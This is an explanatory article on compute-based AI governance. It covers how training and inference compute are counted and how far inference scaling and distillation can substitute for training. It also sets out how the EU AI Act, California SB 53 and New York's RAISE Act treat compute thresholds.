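# Inference Hardware Consolidation and Compute-Based Oversight of AI

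## Why AI oversight counts computation

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through computing power. Governments attach duties or restrictions either to the amount of computation that goes into an AI model or to the chips that perform it. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and since 2023 several governments have singled out models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for compute governance. At the time, training a bigger model on more data was the main way to get a better one. Developers now also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer each time it runs, a practice known as inference scaling.

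### Training and inference

The models behind chatbots consist of very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets through training. The developer feeds the model text or other data, cut into small units called tokens (for text, a word or part of one), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Most of the work happens in one long run, called pre-training, followed by shorter stages such as fine-tuning on particular tasks. Inference means running the finished model, as when a user types a question and the model computes an answer one token at a time. A developer pays for training largely once per model, while inference costs recur for as long as anyone uses the model.

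Answering one query takes far less computation than training a model, but the total across all queries can be large. Sastry and colleagues collected company estimates from before the chatbot boom. Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use to inference in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90% of its workload. Those figures cover search, translation and voice recognition, so they are weak evidence about the companies that build the most capable models, where the split is closer to even. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development.

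AI research and development uses much more computing than final training runs do. Epoch AI estimates that these runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai, and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. Published figures for a model's training compute usually cover only the final run, so they leave out most of the computing the laboratory did to develop the model.

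### How to count operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (an addition, say, or a multiplication) on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the rate per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car travels; the chip's FLOP/s is then the car's speed. Four quantities give the total for a run:

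total FLOP = number of chips × rated FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it reaches in practice. It stays below 100% because processors spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which went on sale in late 2022 and carry a rating of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The run lasts 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, at 40% utilization:

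10,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times as much. The total also depends on the precision of the numbers, because chips work faster on shorter ones. An H100 handling 16-bit numbers has about half the rated speed, so the same 90 days would yield about half the total.

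Someone who knows the model but not the hardware can estimate training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the standard approximation. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the hardware figure above. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes both methods, and the European Commission (2025) includes the hardware-based one in its guidelines for developers.

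The same approximation shows how quickly the computation used for inference can match that used for training. The model in the example uses 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) = 10¹² FLOP per token, or 10¹⁵ for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Its training run used as much computation as 60 billion such answers, so a service that gives a billion a day would match it in 60 days. If the model instead works through 20,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, the service would match it in three days.

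Even that estimate is too low for long reasoning, because each new token also requires computation in proportion to the amount of text the model is taking into account. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues write this term as 2 × layers × width of the attention output × context length. (Attention is the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones.) The term hardly matters for short texts, but with 100 layers, a width of 16,000 and 100,000 tokens of context, it comes to 3.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and adds about a third to the estimate.

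Companies own mixtures of chips, so analysts need a common unit for whole fleets. The H100-equivalent expresses any chip as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines it as a chip's rated 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion, counts as about 0.66 of an H100. The unit measures only rated arithmetic speed, which is a weakness for inference because the speed of a running model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* page listed an estimate that includes both. By that estimate, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for capacity measured in 8-bit operations.

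### The 2024 case for governing through compute

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes, published their paper in February 2024. It is now a historical document, and it partly justified after the fact what governments were already doing. The American chip controls were more than a year old, and President Biden had signed an executive order with a reporting threshold in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on taking office.

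The case for counting computation starts with its importance to the most capable models. The amount used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Researchers had also found scaling laws, mathematical relationships in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and training compute increase. Particular abilities improve less predictably. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored near zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training passed about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. So a FLOP total roughly predicts how capable a model will be, but not which dangerous abilities it will have. The prediction also becomes less accurate over time, because better algorithms have had about the same effect as doubling training compute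 every nine months.

AI development depends on data, algorithms and human talent as well as computing hardware. According to Sastry and colleagues, hardware is better suited to oversight because regulators can detect, withhold and count it, and because few companies supply it.

Large AI data centers can be detected because of their size. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts and needs large buildings, cooling and power connections. Sites have since grown much larger, and Epoch AI puts Amazon's data center for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts, over forty times that example. Epoch AI tracks construction at such sites with satellite images and permits, which is good evidence that outsiders can find them. But finding a building does not reveal what runs inside it. Sastry and colleagues conceded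 that telling AI work from other work would need the owner's cooperation and would raise privacy problems.

Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. Algorithms and trained models are harder to restrict because people can copy them at almost no cost. The paper gives the example of the American government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

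Computation looks easier to measure than, for instance, a research team's talent, because chips come in whole numbers and have published speeds and memory sizes. But chipmakers rarely publish how many they sell, so outsiders have to estimate. Using revenue and prices, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive had given a figure of 3 million. A 15% error is tolerable for following a trend but would be much less acceptable for enforcing a cap.

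The concentrated supply chain supports the other three properties. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A government that can influence either company can influence nearly every large AI project. Sastry and colleagues warned that this concentration could change.

All of this applied to inference as well as training. The same paper noted that most AI computation already went to inference, and that a smaller model could match a larger one by producing many candidate answers and choosing among them. It still argued that rules on deployment alone would fall short. A single copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, too few to find reliably, and thieves might steal a model and run it where regulators cannot reach it. Nor does a model need heavy use to cause widespread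 harm, since a pathogen that one user designs with its help can spread far beyond that user. Development, by contrast, required a large and visible computing cluster. The argument is strong for small deployments but weaker for a service with hundreds of millions of users, or for a laboratory that runs thousands of copies internally, since these need large clusters too. The paper allowed that compute governance could help identify who holds the largest inference capacity.

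### Levers and layers

Five policy levers rely on these properties. Training-compute thresholds trigger duties, such as reporting and safety testing, for models trained with more than a set amount of computation (10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act). Export controls restrict who abroad may buy powerful chips. Monitoring lets a regulator track where large groups of chips are and what they are doing. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, borrowed from banking, require sellers and cloud companies to identify their customers and sometimes to find out what those customers do. Deployment caps limit how much hardware or computation may be used to run models, or when a developer may deploy one.

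Each oversight lever has to be applied to someone, and who that is depends on the structure of the hardware market, which has four layers: design, manufacture and memory, ownership, and use. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design the chips. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that design ends in files that describe the chip's physical layout and go to a factory. The manufacture and memory layer, which TSMC's factories dominate, turns those files into processors. A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, memory and packaging, not processor dies, were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Hyperscalers, the biggest data-center companies, own most of the chips. Use is a separate layer because many AI developers rent chips rather than own them.

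Google's AI chip, the TPU, passes through all four. Google designs its architecture. Another American firm, Broadcom, handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Google then buys the chips for its data centers, where its researchers use some and Anthropic rents others.

Concentration can therefore differ from layer to layer. A new chip designer makes design less concentrated, but if TSMC makes its chips, manufacturing stays as concentrated as before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, which gives them far less control over computing power than TSMC has over chip production. Owners and users can even be rivals. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent an entire data center from xAI, which trains competing models.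 For oversight, concentration at the relevant layer matters more than any overall figure. Export controls work best when there are few designers and manufacturers, KYC rules depend on the owners who rent out chips, and a training threshold applies to the developer, whoever owns the machines.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes compute-based oversight as governance of training, built for a time when a few laboratories ran a few very long computations whose results defined the frontier. That description is too broad for export controls, since a buyer who never receives a chip cannot use it for inference either. It fits thresholds much better, because thousands of additional hours of inference do not change a model's training compute total.

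## How far inference can replace training

Training-compute thresholds ignore inference, which matters more the further inference can replace training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares training to an employee's years of education and inference to the time the employee gets for each task. Extra time can make up for some missing education. If extra inference can make up for a lot of missing training, a threshold singles out the wrong models.

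### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to substitute inference for training is to let the model reason longer before it answers. It generates each token based on the text so far, including its own reasoning, so it can split a problem into steps, detect a mistake and start again. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, drew wide attention to this method. The gains eventually stop because more steps cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, and a long chain of reasoning has more chances to go wrong.

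A developer can instead run the model many times on the same problem and keep one result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and a hundred give 99.4%, so further attempts add almost nothing. If the chance is 0.001%, a hundred attempts give only 0.1%. Repeated sampling makes an occasional success reliable, but it does little for problems that the model practically never solves. It also requires a way to recognise the right attempt, such as a test suite for a program. Without such a check, the developer can take the most common answer (majority voting) or have a model pick the best one. Both methods eventually stop improving with more attempts. In majority voting, for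 example, if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, extra attempts only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

An agent spends inference in a loop of writing a command, running it, reading the result and deciding what to do next, sometimes for millions of tokens. The loop helps most when the result shows whether the agent is on the right track. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt at a task, and in one version of the experiment told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. On FrontierMath, a set of very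 hard mathematics problems, models got 90% of the benefit from their first three submissions. These scores credit a model with its best submission. When the researchers counted only the first or last one, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where models found a good answer and then moved away from it.

Across a large set of tasks, the success rate tends to rise with the logarithm of the computation. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on its cybersecurity tasks by about the same amount. If a doubling adds 3 percentage points, a gain of 30 points takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the tokens. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a 2026 conference paper, traces the smooth overall curve to separate curves for individual tasks, each of which rises within a fairly narrow range of budgets.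 That range depends on the length of the task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a task that takes a skilled person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Each increase in the budget therefore lets the agent complete some longer tasks. The curve flattens when the remaining tasks are beyond the model at any budget. It also flattens when the benchmark has no harder tasks left, in which case the plateau doesn't show the model's limit.

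### Lifting a model over the line

The best-known argument that inference scaling undermines thresholds comes from Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a paper from February of that year, separates inference spent when customers use a model from inference spent inside the training of the next one. For the first case Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

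effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Running it with 10,000 times the usual inference, or four orders of magnitude more, is equivalent under the formula to 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute. That puts the model on a par with one trained with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Matching a model at the EU's 10²⁵ threshold would take only 1/0.7 = 1.43 orders of magnitude more inference, or 27 times the usual amount.

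Whether this is practical depends on how many answers a user needs. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-class model are 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. A user with a single question could have such a model write trillions of tokens before using nearly as much compute as its training did. A company that serves millions of people could not scale up every answer this way, because with 100 times the inference per answer, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this burden may not last, because the price of a given level of capability falls quickly. Even at today's prices, though, the danger to a threshold is heavy spending on a few important tasks.

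In October 2025, Ord published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with a more cautious abstract. In February, Ord wrote that inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds; in the revision, it would "potentially undermine" measures that rely on them. Ord also changed a heading about "breaking" the strategy to one about complicating it. Ord had expected the value of securing a model's parameters against theft to fall, and now expects it to fall "somewhat". The revision also adds a countervailing risk. A thief or terrorist who wants help with a small number of tasks, such as obtaining a weapon, can pay for a great deal of inference on each, so more models become good enough to help.

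The evidence on the exchange rate is nearly the same in both versions. Each equates a tenfold increase in inference compute with a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute and includes the example of the 10²⁴ model, although the later version drops the 0.7 formula from its discussion of deployment. Both also acknowledge that many techniques reach plateaus. The later version adds an argument for keeping thresholds. Models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be those that used the most computation. This is a good reason to expect a threshold to keep identifying the leading models. But a model far less capable than those can still be dangerous, so the argument gives weaker support for assuming that everything below the threshold is safe, which was the February paper's concern.

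### The exchange rate

Developers have traded training against inference for years, including in the opposite direction from the one that worries Ord. A company can train a smaller model on more data than would be most efficient for training alone and save computation every time someone uses it. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes this technique and cites a rule of thumb from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who surveyed several such techniques in 2023. They found that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of computation in either training or inference by using more in the other. In Ord's reading of their work, and in later summaries, saving one order of magnitude of training takes one to two orders of magnitude more inference. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* adds that the trade works only within a limited span, often a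 few orders of magnitude. On a chart with training on one axis and inference on the other, the combinations that give equal performance form an L. Training and inference can replace each other in the bend, but along the arms, adding more of one saves almost none of the other.

Villalobos and Atkinson wrote before reasoning models existed. The most direct test with newer models is *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). It was a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty that would cap training compute. Ruiloba Portilla combined scores and token counts from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main analysis covers GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam and a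 test of reasoning over long documents. It groups models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and into eight bands of token use. The score for each combination of bands is the average of its best results, up to ten.

On GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude and notes that it agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude; 1.4 would be a factor of 25. Both figures are between one and two orders of magnitude. On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models in the next higher band of training compute.

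Token counts are an imperfect measure of computation, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. Under the standard recipe for efficient training, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so fourteen times the tokens would take only about four and a half times the computation. Real models often depart from that recipe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). At that ratio, fourteen times the tokens would take ten times the computation. A developer who wanted to stay below a threshold would therefore need less computation than the token counts suggest, though how much less depends on the model's design.

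These two models are also the cleanest comparison in the study, since OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger one scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage in these gains was mostly on the harder benchmarks, although it did not track difficulty exactly. Ruiloba Portilla concludes at one point that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks, but this comparison points the other way, because the smaller model gets less from extra tokens on hard tasks and so has the most trouble catching up there. Each estimated gain rests on just two measurements, one at low reasoning effort and one at high.

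Ruiloba Portilla also grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that scores plateaued in every period. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks their scores peaked at a higher token count. The gain per additional token showed no consistent trend. Ruiloba Portilla takes this as evidence that training compute still limits what inference can achieve.

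The data support that conclusion only loosely. Public results are sparse when sorted by training compute, tokens and date together, and training compute is an estimate for most closed models. The averages include only top scorers, and neighbouring token bands contain different models, so a flat or falling line can mean that the models using the most tokens happen to be mediocre, not that any one model stopped improving. On a test such as AIME, scores also flatten as they approach 100%. The benchmarks are mostly science and mathematics questions with checkable answers, and each result comes from a single benchmark run, so the study does not measure repeated sampling. The exchange rate is a plausible average for exam questions but may differ for long tasks.

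### Long tasks and large teams

McFadyen and colleagues avoid the problem of comparing different models by tracking each model as its token budget grows. They used up to twelve models released between April 2025 and April 2026 and seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced older parts with a summary so the model could continue. The table gives the average gain from exceeding the usual budget on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget to put the benchmarks on a common scale.

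| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
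| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks flat only because the budget rose by little more than a third; all six models tested on it were still improving at the limit. All ten models tested on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were also still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, the models had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by almost as much as the average gain. Performance therefore does plateau in some kinds of work, but nobody has yet used enough tokens to find the plateau in others.

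In AISI's tests on shorter cybersecurity tasks, the best recent models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. Raising the budget twentyfold, to 50 million tokens, increased that task length about sevenfold, to about 14 hours. AISI also has a simulated network attack, estimated at 20 hours of expert work, which no model completed with a budget below 30 million tokens. An earlier study of such simulations, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found no plateau in seven models released up to February 2026. In later data from McFadyen and colleagues, two of five models levelled off on the 20-hour attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack. The older Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low level, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for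 it.

FrontierMath showed a similar split between generations. The two oldest models' scores flattened first, while most later models kept improving. This supports Ord's October argument that better models also make better use of inference. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training compute, because newer models also differ in their data and methods. Since algorithms keep improving, a new model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP would have some of the newer generation's ability to use a large inference budget.

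Teams of agents could move the plateau further if they did more than use tokens faster. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small company, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others. They compared this team with a single agent that had to produce as many tokens as the eight-hire team, and with eight agents that worked separately before another copy of the model chose among their answers. All three did better on average than an ordinary single agent, by similar margins. On the benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, longer thinking alone produced about four fifths of the gain.

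Larger teams were often no better than smaller ones. On a test of olympiad-level proofs, the single agent scored 23.8%, a company with up to four hires scored 45.2%, and one with up to eight scored 39.0%. The eight-hire company also did worse than a single agent on two of three coding benchmarks. On open-ended engineering and research problems that ran for up to 12 hours, it scored 18.1% and the single agent scored 18.5%. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports a related result for small models that operate a computer. Success rose more slowly than computation as the models generated more candidate plans, and a simpler single-agent design did better with far fewer tokens. Both studies used models well below the frontier, so they are weak evidence about what the strongest models can do in teams.

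The Avalon team's clear advantage was speed, as it reached its scores in about a third of the time that one agent needed for the same number of tokens. This matters a lot for very large tasks, because waiting time limits how much inference one agent can use. In September 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and they proved that solutions can break down in finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents took about 88 hours and a computer check of the proof took another 17. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would have cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6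 Astra, OpenAI's best model on sale at the time. One agent would need 190 years to write that much at 50 tokens a second, the speed that Zarov and colleagues assume in their estimates.

OpenAI has not published the size of the model it used. If each token took 10¹² FLOP, as for the 500-billion-parameter model in the previous section, 300 billion tokens would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP, not counting the compute the agents used for reading. This is about 0.5% of the training run in the same example. With a model ten times as large, the total would still have been below 10²⁵ FLOP. Inference that uses little compute compared with a frontier training run can therefore produce a historically important result. But the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so the case shows what inference adds to a very strong model and is not evidence that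 a model below the threshold could have done the same.

### Training on expensive answers

In Ord's second case, the developer uses extra inference to produce training data. A model gives better answers when it reasons for a long time, or samples many solutions and keeps the verified ones, than when it answers quickly. The developer then trains a new model to give answers of that quality directly, which is called distillation. The new model can also reason at length, and its still better answers can be used to train a third. Unlike extra inference at deployment, this makes the gain permanent, because the developer runs the long reasoning once and every later user benefits.

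The method has worked in the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started in 2017 with an untrained network. At each step the program combined the network with a search through possible moves and played 25,000 games against itself. It then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the outcome of each game. A better network made the next search stronger. After 36 hours the program surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it reached a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without any search the final network still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional, and it had learned most of that skill from games played with search. Improvement eventually stopped when the network could no longer learn anything useful from its own search.

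Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could generate reliable training data for itself. Mathematics and programming come closest to this, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. For an essay or a business plan, the developer has to rely on another model to judge the output, and errors can pass into the next generation. Ord notes that the process could also level off quickly, need a larger model at every step, or take years of engineering. In the October version, Ord adds that no laboratory had yet been seen to make the full loop work for language models, and that this "should give pause" about its usefulness.

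Parts of the loop are already in use. Ord cites reports that OpenAI generated training data for its o3 model by running o1 many times, and that xAI used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model attempts problems and training then strengthens whatever led to success. Ord thinks this much reinforcement learning did not significantly improve Grok 4's performance, perhaps because the method is very inefficient. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study, tested models that retry a problem after feedback, partly to find out whether the corrected answers could serve as training data for the same model or a weaker one.

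Zarov and colleagues' comparison includes a model taught in this general way, Inkling Small, which was distilled from a stronger teacher. It uses 12 billion parameters per token, the same as Avalon-M1-Mini, which had no such teacher. As a single agent, Inkling Small solved 47.1% of a set of hard software tasks, compared with 27.5% for Avalon-M1-Mini. The teacher may explain only part of the difference, because Inkling Small also has more than twice as many total parameters and comes from a different base model.

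Ruiloba Portilla looked for indirect signs of the loop. Models shrank by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make training most efficient, while the amount of text they trained on grew. Small models are cheaper to run, including for generating training data. But companies that serve millions of customers have the same reason to prefer small models, so we would expect this trend with or without distillation.

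The computation involved can be large, and most of it may fall outside the final training run. Suppose a developer wants a trillion tokens of verified solutions from a model with 500 billion parameters and keeps one solution in ten. Generating ten trillion tokens takes 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a new model of the same size on the trillion tokens kept takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training one a tenth of that size takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Whether the new model crosses a threshold then depends on whether the rule counts the computation that produced its training data. Ord assumes that the EU's rule counts it. But the rule requires oversight only once a developer places the model on the European market, and a laboratory could complete several rounds of distillation before then.

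## What the laws count and how they could count inference

Three laws use training compute to determine which AI models are subject to extra requirements: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. None of them counts the computation customers use when they run a finished model. They differ in how they treat inference used to make a model, such as generating its training data.

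### The European Union's AI Act

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider, usually the developer, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as posing a systemic risk. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

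Under the general rule, providers must count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Generating the ten trillion tokens in the previous section's example would therefore add 10²⁵ FLOP to the total for the small model distilled from them, putting it over the threshold even though its own training took only 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A model's attempts at problems during reinforcement learning presumably count too.

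Providers may omit from the total the computation used for safety tests, failed experiments and training separate models that grade answers. They may also omit the computation used to generate data that anyone can access, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer could therefore reduce its total by publishing its generated data, though competitors could then train on it.

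A more important exclusion covers the compute used to train a parent model, whose output is then used to train a new one. Suppose a laboratory does four rounds of distillation, each time generating data with its latest model and training a new model from scratch, at a total of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per round. The four rounds use 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 8 × 10²⁴ counts toward the last model's legal total, because the earlier rounds went into training its parents. If the laboratory kept improving one model instead, the compute from every round would count, since the guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after pre-training begins as part of one life cycle.

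According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify someone else's model become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and even then they have to document only what they changed.

The guidelines accept an error of 30% in the estimate, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used slightly more than 10²⁵. Providers must make the estimate before the large pre-training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, so oversight can begin well before release. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

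The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. This is the Act's main protection against a model that becomes dangerous through inference. The protection is still new, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes that the panel of 60 experts had only recently met for the first time.

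The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to spare local companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In September 2026 Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force. The EU's May 2026 amendments to the AI Act mainly postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, a timeline updated in October 2026).

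### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The definition does not mention generated training data. If the small distilled model above had learned from ten times as much generated text, its total would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more than 10²⁶ if the compute used to generate that text counted, so a court or regulator would have to decide what "training" includes.

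The California law has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model. But in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

New York's law now resembles California's. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the final threshold as 10²⁶ operations, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that New York adopted California's definition of covered models. The original bill also required more than $100 million in computing costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with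 California Law* explains that the amendments replaced that test with California's requirement of more than $500 million in annual revenue. In both states, the revenue test picks out large developers only among those that have already trained a model above the compute threshold, so it does not bring in a high-revenue company whose models all fall below it.

The United States has no federal compute threshold. Until it was revoked, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It let the Secretary of Commerce substitute other technical conditions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. An executive order from December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge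 state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Status, December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
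| Inference by customers | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Generating training data | Counted unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
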